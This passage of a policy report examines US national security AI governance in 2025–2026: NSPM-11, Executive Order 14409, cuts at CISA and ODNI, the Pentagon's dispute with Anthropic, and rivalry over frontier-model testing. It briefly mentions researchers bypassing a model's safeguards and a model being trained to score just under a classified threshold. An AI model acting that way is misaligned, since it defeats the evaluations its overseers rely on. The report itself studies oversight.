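| Autonomous weapons | The Pentagon's 2023 directive stayed in place | A new version within 90 days, then yearly reviews |
| Vendors | No comparable ban | No company may be able to disable or materially change a system without government approval |

In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House justified the change by accusing NSM-25 of burdening AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and making the military dependent on single vendors. The second charge is doubtful because, according to the same fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks in May 2026, while NSM-25 was still in force.

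For civilian safety bodies, the change matters most in testing. Biden's officials had relied on NIST, but Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Secretary or mention NIST in it. He named the NSA's AI Security Center for a role in partnerships with companies, which could include joint red-teaming. He also ordered a roadmap for more computing power, and the roadmap should include a test range for national security AI. The memorandum does not mention the Pentagon's test office either, though that office had four decades of experience judging whether military systems work.

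National security agencies thus gained testing duties, but with little independence. They must send their test methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review before publishing them, and they have to publish them only "where appropriate". NSPM-11 mainly covers AI that these agencies use themselves. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued three days earlier, covers classified tests of models' cyber abilities.

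Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing, but must report each one to the White House.

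### Were the guardrails removed?

*What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, assesses NSPM-11 in separate essays by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had doubted CDAO's move, sees "more continuity than change". He points out that Biden's memorandum also kept humans responsible for military AI, and that experts from both parties have long wanted this. He also thinks updating the directive on autonomous weapons makes sense, depending on what the new version contains.

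The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC objected that Trump had rescinded the prohibited uses and minimum practices without replacing them with a comparable framework. It also noted that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional rights protect many noncitizens too.

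EPIC has the better argument about the text. Horowitz compares the principles, which are similar, but a list of prohibited uses specifies what commanders may not do, and a rule that they remain accountable does not. The list also gives a lawyer or a tester something to cite when a superior wants to go ahead. EPIC gives too little weight to Trump's order for a new governance policy. He asked for the policy to match the rules for other federal AI as far as appropriate, and if it contains firm limits, much of the gap could close.

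Horowitz's own main worry was implementation. He doubted that people would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, because a chain of command provides accountability only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks. This is a serious weakness when the chain ends with the president.

Although Vinh Nguyen had lost his NSA job on Trump's orders ten months earlier, he described NSPM-11 favorably, as an attempt to combine speed with safeguards in which the government tests technology it can't build for itself. But he wanted Congress to write the main elements into law, including the ban on unlawful surveillance and money for independent evaluation. His advice fits the history of NSM-25, which another president rescinded with a single sentence in a memorandum.

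### The updates due by autumn 2026

Trump's first deadlines fell on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon was supposed to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, by then. The directive dates from 2012, and its 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set rules meant to make failures less likely and less harmful. NSPM-11 put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

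Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine combat veteran, thought 90 days was too short to assess how changes might endanger American troops. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then restrict American bases. He also asked whether the Pentagon's new autonomous warfare group had any staff devoted to preventing civilian harm. The law firm Crowell & Moring also warned, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), that the revision could radically change the American approach.

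By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the new directive. If it hadn't, the 2023 safeguards were still in force three months after the deadline. It is harder to tell whether officials met the other deadlines, because one of the documents due in September was a classified annex and the agencies' new test methods, due on 3 October, may never be public. Congress might act first on weapons, since a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

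### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Trump's rule on vendors followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their products. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the new terms, but the company refused.

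On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a supply chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

The courts have split over the Pentagon's two legal grounds for designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on secure procurement. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing national security work.

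Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In the latest available assessment, from 20 November, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) argued that the court would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favored the executive. The request still appeared to be pending.

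Anthropic is a supplier, not a government unit, so its treatment is little direct evidence of how well such units are insulated from politics. The Pentagon also had a real concern, since a military can't safely depend on a tool that its maker might restrict in a crisis. But the California ruling is strong evidence that officials used a security power to punish a critic, which makes it hard to argue that defense AI is free of political influence. Meanwhile, CAISI's agreement to test Anthropic's models was still in effect in 2026, so the civilian office was working with a company whose products the Pentagon had ordered removed from its systems.

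## CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

CISA and ODNI both have security missions and exist by statute, but neither seems to have protected them from politics. By the summer of 2026, CISA had lost almost a third of its staff and ODNI nearly half, while NIST had lost about a fifth by early that year.

### CISA's AI team

CISA treated AI mostly as a cybersecurity problem. Its AI Roadmap called for using AI in cyber defense and protecting AI systems from attack, according to *Lisa Einstein*, a short Stanford HAI biography. The Roadmap also covered malicious uses of AI against critical infrastructure. Einstein had run the agency's AI efforts since 2023, and in August 2024 CISA named her its first chief AI officer.

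Lisa Einstein, CISA's chief AI officer, resigned in February 2025. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA's chief AI officer resigned last month* (2025) reported that she left voluntarily and had turned down the deferred resignation offer. Einstein had held posts at CISA since 2022 but was still a probationary employee, so the agency could easily have dismissed her.

CISA was about to hire roughly five more people for her team when the layoffs and the hiring freeze stopped it. Protecting power grids from AI-assisted attacks seems to qualify for the freeze's national security exemption, and it is unclear why the exemption didn't save these jobs.

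When Nextgov/FCW asked about the AI office, a spokesperson replied that "talented and dedicated experts across the agency" were working on the issue, which leaves it unclear whether the office still existed. More than a year later, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reported that CISA had never replaced Einstein.

There is no public count of the people who worked on AI at CISA before or after the cuts. The agency kept issuing AI guidance with the NSA, most recently in October 2026. But it was slow to get access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed officials in spring 2026. Axios found that other agencies received it first, and an industry source described CISA as "at the table, not in the game" in the government's response.

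### The loss of a third of CISA's staff

In April 2025 CISA was planning to remove about 1,300 people by cutting half its full-time staff and 40% of its contractors, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025). Officials were still revising the plan, and its numbers don't fit together well, because half of CISA's 3,292 employees is more than 1,600. The actual loss was smaller. According to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), nearly 1,000 employees had been fired or had quit by August 2026, but that total doesn't separate dismissals from resignations.

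Many of the people who left were managers. By June 2025 nearly all of CISA's operational divisions and at least half its regional offices had no permanent leader, according to Defense One's *2026 budget proposal would axe one-third of CISA workforce* (2025). The agency had no permanent director either. Trump's nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026, and Nick Andersen was still acting director that September.

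The table sets the administration's budget requests beside the funding agreement that Congress reached in January 2026.

| Stage | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2026 budget | About $2.9 billion | 3,292 |
| Request for fiscal 2026 | $495 million less | 2,324 |
| Congressional agreement for 2026 | $2.6 billion, about $300 million less | Enough to carry out CISA's legal missions |
| Request for fiscal 2027 | Up to $707 million less | Up to 766 fewer |

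Congress thus accepted more than half of the cut Trump wanted for 2026. Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026) reported that CISA had already lost many of its employees.

Legislators tried to stop further losses through a budget bill that would bar CISA from cutting staff so far that it "lacks sufficient staff to effectively carry out its statutory missions", according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026). The bill would also require at least ten regional offices and a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. These last two requirements are easy to check, but "sufficient" leaves the agency's leaders a lot of discretion. None of the three requirements concerns AI.

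An unrelated dispute then delayed the money. Democrats refused to fund immigration enforcement without reforms, and the Department of Homeland Security was partly shut down for 76 days. Trump signed the department's 2026 funding law on 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete* (2026).

For 2027 the administration asked for an even deeper cut, of 766 jobs. Axios described this as a quarter of the staff, but it would be about a third of the roughly 2,300 people who remained, possibly because the request counts funded posts that are vacant. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, put the possible layoffs at 900.

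In March 2026 Andersen planned to hire more than 300 people for "mission critical" roles at CISA. By September about 250 prospective employees were awaiting clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). If that means security clearance, CISA's mission slowed the replacement of the staff it had lost.

Andersen gave priority to operational teams and regional staff. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) described the aim as rebuilding core teams, which may or may not include AI specialists. Even if all 300 hires start work, they will replace less than a third of the people who left, and the 2027 request would remove more than twice as many people as the hiring would add.

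### Trump's grievance over the 2020 election

CISA helps state and local officials protect election systems. After Trump lost the 2020 election and falsely claimed it was stolen, the agency's director, Chris Krebs, publicly vouched for the election's security, and Trump fired him. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the president still associates CISA with Krebs's "over-the-top claims" and not with protecting chemical plants or telecom networks.

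One anonymous source can't establish a president's motives, but the administration's public complaints fit that source's account. Officials accused CISA of politicization and bureaucratic overreach. Temple-Raston and Smalley reported that the White House also resented what it saw as the agency's suppression of conservative views in its work on election interference and misinformation.

The 2026 budget request would have abolished CISA's election security program, which had 14 posts and a budget of $39.6 million. The program accounted for only about 8% of the money the administration wanted to cut from CISA and less than 2% of the jobs. Most of the proposed cuts therefore affected staff who did not work on elections, including those who analyzed risks to infrastructure.

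Some of this was probably part of a broader attempt to shrink civilian cybersecurity. Defense One reported that the same budget proposed cutting more than 30% of the staff at the Energy Department's office for protecting the electric grid, with which Trump had no known dispute. The administration also wanted to increase spending on infrastructure security within CISA, so it didn't object to everything the agency did. A milder argument for cuts is that some experts had doubted CISA's effectiveness at protecting infrastructure before 2025, but that would be an odd reason to abandon hiring its AI team.

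### The reorganization of ODNI

ODNI was already shrinking when Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced its reorganization on 20 August 2025. It had nearly 2,000 employees when she took office in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). Gabbard planned to reach about 1,300 by eliminating posts, leaving vacancies unfilled and sending staff on loan back to their own agencies. Defense One's *ODNI to shrink further under new reorganization plan* (2025) also put the remaining cut at 200.

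Going from 2,000 to 1,300 is a 35% reduction. ODNI promised "over 40%" in its press release (2025) and "nearly 50%" in the fact sheet published with it.

Gabbard called the changes "ODNI 2.0". The table lists her decision on each of the main units, along with the reasons and yearly savings given in the fact sheet.

| Unit | Decision | Stated reason | Claimed saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Move core functions elsewhere in ODNI | Duplicated other offices and helped justify censorship | $7 million |
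| National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Move core functions elsewhere in ODNI | Duplicated other offices, and global health was not ODNI's job | $29 million |
| Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Move core functions elsewhere in ODNI | Duplicated other offices | $10 million |
| National Intelligence University | Merge into the National Defense University | Too narrow to stand alone | $40 million |
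| External Research Council | Close | Gave partisans a role in intelligence | Not listed |
| Strategic Futures Group, which made long-range forecasts | Close | Promoted a political agenda | Not listed |

The listed savings add up to $86 million, about an eighth of the $700 million a year that Gabbard promised. If the rest came from the 700 departing employees, each would have to cost almost $900,000 a year. Much of the remainder would therefore have to come from contracts, buildings or other spending.

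Some of Gabbard's reasons were ordinary managerial concerns, such as the fact sheet's accurate point that several government offices coordinate work on cyber threats. Others were openly about Trump's grievances. The fact sheet called the 2017 assessment of Russian election interference "manufactured" and linked the Foreign Malign Influence Center's predecessor to Twitter's removal of a 2020 story about Joe Biden's son Hunter. Gabbard also faulted a draft forecast from the Strategic Futures Group because its agenda "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Her objection is direct evidence of political pressure on what analysts could write, because a forecast that contradicts the president's priorities may still be correct.

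Two of the dismantled centers had gathered intelligence on cyberattacks and biological weapons, which are among CAISI's main concerns. Gabbard moved their core work partly to the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies. By July 2026, about 20 of the council's people had been removed or had left, including senior officers responsible for Russia, China and Europe, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026). It is not known whether the experts on cyber or biological threats were among them.

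### AI coordination and IARPA

ODNI kept the post that coordinates AI across the intelligence agencies. John Beieler, ODNI's top science adviser, became chief AI officer in 2024 and led a council of his counterparts from all 18 agencies, according to Federal News Network's *S&T official picked to lead intelligence community’s AI work*. ODNI's leadership page shows that by late November 2026 Allison Curran held the post and chaired the council. Curran is also director of science and technology and deputy director for policy and capabilities, which gives her more seniority than Beieler had but presumably less time for AI.

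ODNI's May 2025 organization chart (ODNI 2025) still showed a separate assistant director for science and technology. By late 2026 ODNI also had an Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technologies, whose director looks after the agencies' needs for new technology and supports the administration's commercial policy.

None of these documents gives the number of people coordinating AI before or after the cuts. ODNI's overall staff may have fallen by nearly half while its AI staff grew, or the council may now have very little support.

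In the August reorganization, Gabbard told the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research arm, to find solutions to "near-term gaps" instead of investing in long-term concepts that might never be relevant. The following April, IARPA launched five AI programs and presented them as part of ODNI 2.0 (IARPA, 2026). Companies could compete to build prototypes under flexible contracts, and IARPA's director, Russell Miller, wanted to draw on commercial innovation, according to ExecutiveGov's *IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities*.

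IARPA exists largely to fund ideas that may fail or take many years. It kept doing AI work, but its purpose changed. As with the Pentagon's AI office, the administration supported AI it could use soon and had less patience for the rest. There are no public figures for how much money or how many researchers IARPA lost.

### Pulte's firings and Clayton's attempt to undo them

When Gabbard left in June 2026, Trump made Bill Pulte acting director. Pulte, a political ally who regulated federal mortgage agencies, had no national security experience. Trump told reporters that ODNI was "unnecessary and or too big" and that many of its people "shouldn't be there", according to *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026).

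Pulte began by firing six people and sending 45 back to their home agencies, CBS News reported in *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* (2026). A source told the network that they had either no tasks or outdated ones. Four more rounds followed within about five weeks. Data that the administration gave Congress in July showed about 200 departures since 1 June, some of which may have happened under Gabbard.

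Pulte claimed on 28 July to have removed about 30% of the staff, which would leave roughly 900 of the initial 1,300 people. Lillis, Holmes and colleagues could not confirm his figure, and found that many of the people he described as fired had returned to their home agencies and kept their government jobs (*Trump’s new intelligence chief takes over an office in turmoil*). ODNI's staff losses were therefore easier on employees than CISA's, although the office still had to work without those people.

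The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor and former financial regulator, as the permanent director that same night. By November he was asking some of the people who had been sent back if they would return, according to an NBC News report quoted in Political Wire's *New Intelligence Chief Trying to Reverse Staff Cuts* (2026). He may find it hard to persuade them. A US official told Lillis and colleagues that ODNI had gone from a posting intelligence officers wanted to one they avoid.

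### Distrust and the wish for a smaller office

Trump's distrust is one plausible explanation for the cuts at ODNI, and long-standing criticism of the office is another. Critics had called it redundant and overstaffed for two decades, and Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, had proposed capping it at 650 full-time staff, according to *Fifth Round of Layoffs at ODNI Under Acting Director* (Suciu, 2026). Members of both parties agreed that the office had grown too large, which helps explain why it had fewer defenders in Congress than CISA.

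But officials who mainly wanted a leaner ODNI would have first decided what it should do. Mike Casey, a former head of its counterintelligence center who had also worked for Senate Democrats, agreed that parts of the office were too big but said of its leaders, "They haven’t really rethought the things it does, they’ve just fired people." Julia Curlee, who worked on intelligence programs in Trump's White House until 2025, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that ODNI seemed to be "a fat target to punish the 'deep state.'"

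The choice of targets also suggests that distrust played a large part. The National Counterterrorism Center was ODNI's biggest component and an obvious place to look for savings, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the June cuts did not seem to affect it much. The units that worked on foreign influence and long-range forecasts had annoyed Trump's allies and were among the first to be cut. A security mission may have helped the counterterrorism center, but it did not help units whose security work had political consequences.

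The CIA is a useful comparison because Trump's complaints about the "deep state" cover it too. In May 2025 the Washington Post reported that the administration planned to cut about 1,200 CIA positions over several years, partly by hiring fewer people. The agency's total staff is classified, so the percentage cut is uncertain. The CIA's chief AI officer sat on ODNI's council in 2024, but there is no public account of how the reductions affected the agency's AI specialists. The CIA may also have regained some officers when ODNI returned borrowed staff to their home agencies.

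The CIA's influence grew while ODNI's declined. By July 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe was effectively the president's main intelligence adviser, and he won an argument with Pulte over how much to redact from documents on the 2020 election. Trump evidently trusted Ratcliffe, but he had also trusted Gabbard and Pulte enough to put them in charge of ODNI. A US official told Lillis and colleagues that both Gabbard and Pulte saw ODNI "in an adversarial way". If so, they differed from Ratcliffe in their attitude to the institution they ran. Trump later appointed Clayton, who within about three months was trying to get some of ODNI's staff back.

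## The 2026 dispute over who tests frontier models

In spring 2026, alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials in several departments to compete for the job of testing frontier models, which had mainly been CAISI's. Because civilian and national security bodies wanted the same job, the outcome allows a more direct comparison between them than the 2025 staff cuts do.

### A director removed within days

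In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI. He lasted four days, according to Axios. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. But the Washington Post reported that officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

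The two accounts are compatible, and the Post's fits the timing, since Hegseth had declared Anthropic's Claude a supply chain risk about seven weeks earlier. If the Post is right, the civilian center lost a director for political reasons, much as the NSA had lost its data scientist Vinh Nguyen in 2025. Both men were technical specialists who lost their posts over earlier work.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, was an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. He had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Officials evidently still wanted a leader with scientific experience.

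### The May agreements and the missing announcement

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. Together with its renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, these gave it access to models from five leading American developers. It had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

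Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This lets testers measure what a model can do if someone defeats its safeguards, but these versions are more dangerous than the products on sale. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments and let staff from other agencies take part. In June 2025 Lutnick had given CAISI the lead only in unclassified evaluations, so the center was moving toward work that national security officials might consider theirs.

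Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, reported that CAISI took the announcement off the government's website within days, on Friday 8 May, because of what the Washington Post called "sensitivity" from the White House. By the following Monday the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately explained the removal.

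The agreements themselves seem to have remained in effect. Later that month David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was still citing CAISI's tests as proof that companies were cooperating with the government. The White House apparently objected to the publicity, or to Commerce claiming the role while officials were still arguing over who should have it.

### Plans for the Pentagon and ODNI

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wanted to give national security agencies more of the testing. In late April his office was discussing a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety tests of AI models used by federal, state and local governments, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). One source said the plan predated Mythos. The plan covered only government use, so CAISI could have kept testing models for the commercial market.

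Cairncross then proposed a center inside ODNI to evaluate new models, which threatened CAISI more directly than his previous idea. Uren reported that the Post's sources called the resulting conflict between Commerce and national security aides a "knife fight".

ODNI would have been an unstable place to put the tests. Gabbard had broken up its cyber and biosecurity centers in August 2025, and Bill Pulte began firing its staff a few weeks after Cairncross made his proposal. The order Trump eventually signed gave ODNI no part in testing.

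In May, Trump called off the signing of an earlier draft of the order hours before the ceremony, reportedly at Sacks's urging. According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier, 2026), Sacks argued that the order might slow American companies while their lead over China was narrow. He also argued that developers were already working with the government before releasing their models, partly through CAISI's voluntary tests, which he used as a reason not to give anyone further authority.

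Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for the draft, reportedly because he thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and critical infrastructure. Neither man knew in advance that Trump would postpone it. Congress created Cairncross's office in 2021, but Frazier argues that it has few powers of its own and depends on its director's standing with the president.

### How Executive Order 14409 divides the work

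Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its testing rules concern only a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside them.

| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and Commerce through NIST |
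| Decide whether a model is covered | The NSA's director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials |
| Design a voluntary framework for early access | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Choose the trusted partners that get early access | Developers and the government together | Not specified |

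The process starts with the benchmark, which measures how well a model performs cyber tasks. The order doesn't define the threshold or explain how the three lead agencies should divide the technical work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed both among the details Congress might want to examine. The order also relies on existing funding, although CISA, one of the three agencies, was already short of staff.

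The NSA's director then decides which models are above the threshold. This is the most important power in the order, and the director can use it without consulting Commerce. The sentence that grants it is ambiguous because it directly follows one about sharing assessments with developers and researchers. Senator Ted Budd read it as also letting the NSA decide when to share the results.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can offer the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which might include companies that run critical infrastructure. Press reports often described this as 30 days before public release, which comes later. The draft that Trump had refused to sign allowed up to 90 days, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new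 models* (2026).

Developers may decline to take part at any stage. The order rules out mandatory licensing and gives the government no new power to delay a model that scores alarmingly high. The Congressional Research Service warned that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, if the threshold covered too few models or if the review was too short.

Commerce has only a consulting role on the benchmark and the framework. Trump did not mention CAISI, and three days later he also left NIST out of NSPM-11. Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing the work he had assigned to a new group.

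This order is the strongest evidence from 2025 and 2026 for the claim about national security status, because a civilian safety body lost ground to the NSA on a task it was already performing. But Treasury, the first agency the order names, is also civilian, and Bessent did not oversee any AI testing. Treasury's place in the order probably reflects his part in pushing for it. Influence with the president seems to have mattered at least as much as security status.

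### The halt to publication

A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that carrying out Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

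The Journal linked the instruction to fears that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those fears could justify withholding a report on how to defeat an American model's safeguards. They are a weaker reason to stop reports on Chinese models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves. CAISI had published an evaluation of one such model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as recently as 1 May.

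Officials seem to have wanted to control the subject more than to suppress bad news. There is no sign that a particular finding had embarrassed the administration, and the halt also covered reports on Chinese models, which the White House had requested and Lutnick had celebrated. Either way, CAISI could no longer decide to publish an evaluation, which is a clear loss of political insulation. The loss came with the decision to treat testing as a national security matter, so in this case security status reduced CAISI's freedom to report.

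Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help later researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe models. He asked that CAISI keep working alongside the other agencies and publish its research "to the extent possible". He also praised the NSA's expertise and did not ask Trump to change the order.

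That phrase gives the White House wide discretion to refuse. ABC News found that members of Congress were still asking about the missing reports in August. CAISI had not resumed publishing its research by early November, although it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing guidance on AI incidents in October.

### Commerce's export controls

Executive Order 14409 had not given anyone the power to impose export controls, but Lutnick still had it. In the second week of June he imposed them on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company took both models offline. Mythos 5 was restricted to vetted organizations, while Fable 5 was for general use and had stronger safeguards.

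Officials were worried about a report in which Amazon researchers claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify exploitable software flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was, but it trained a new filter that it said blocked the method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the administration let about 100 organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it told Anthropic that it was lifting the remaining controls, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). For about two weeks, a civilian department's controls also affected the NSA, which had been relying on the latest version of Mythos.

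CAISI helped test the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that the center's researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Commerce's own testers rated the original safeguards more highly than the export controls implied. But the public learned of this result from Anthropic, which benefited from it. As long as CAISI can't publish its findings, developers can choose to disclose only the favorable ones.

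Other companies soon became more cautious. After talking to officials, OpenAI at first limited three GPT-5.6 models to selected partners, though it said it did not want such reviews to become the long-term default. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. Both companies acted before the voluntary framework was finished. Whatever the order promised about licensing, developers had good reason to cooperate because they had seen Lutnick take two models off the market.

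The controls restored Lutnick's influence, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but did not settle who was in charge. Fall and Cairncross were each holding technical meetings in Washington. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. An official said his appointment had been understood as temporary from the start. That may be true, but NIST's May announcement called him simply "director". NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of CAISI and was already looking at candidates, Bennet reported. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had still not done so by early November, so the center had been without a full-time head for more than three months.

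### The August deadlines

The lead agencies had until 1 August to produce the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials discussed it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, described the document discussed at that meeting as a draft and was unsure whether it was finished.

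The administration met the deadline for the framework, by its own account. It is harder to tell whether the benchmark was ready, because the order requires the benchmark to be classified.

The White House decided not to publish the framework either. Only participating companies would see it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order had not required publication. But the framework was supposed to contain ordinary procedural rules on confidentiality, insider risk, intellectual property and which partners get early access, and it is hard to see how publishing those would help an attacker. Keeping the benchmark secret is easier to defend, because a developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to score just below the threshold.

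Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to regulating such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said in the institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that outsiders could not judge the quality of the benchmarks or see who was shaping the framework. Participating companies can object to rules they dislike, but researchers who might find the rules too weak can't read them.

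The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and whether participating companies could share models with foreign governments. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That may overstate the order's terms, but it fairly describes what Anthropic experienced in June.

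Little is public about how the process has worked since then. The NSA wants access to all AI models and is reportedly examining unreleased ones, so it seems to be using its new position. It is not clear whether those reviews take place under the framework.

### Closer control by the White House

In October the White House moved to take closer control of CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center.

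If that is right, the White House helped run CAISI from about April, before Trump signed the order or anyone halted publication. Lutnick's reasons are not public. He may have shared control of the center in the hope of keeping it in his department, since Cairncross was then looking for somewhere else to put testing.

On 8 November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The sources were two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. They may have been describing the plan reported in October or a looser arrangement for more of the staff.

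Critics worry that political staff could now change or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but extra money wouldn't restore the center's ability to release a finding that Trump disliked.

The informality is also a concern because it makes it harder to tell who decided to withhold a report. A formal transfer would leave an order that Congress could read and question, but under an informal one, the center still belongs to Commerce on paper.

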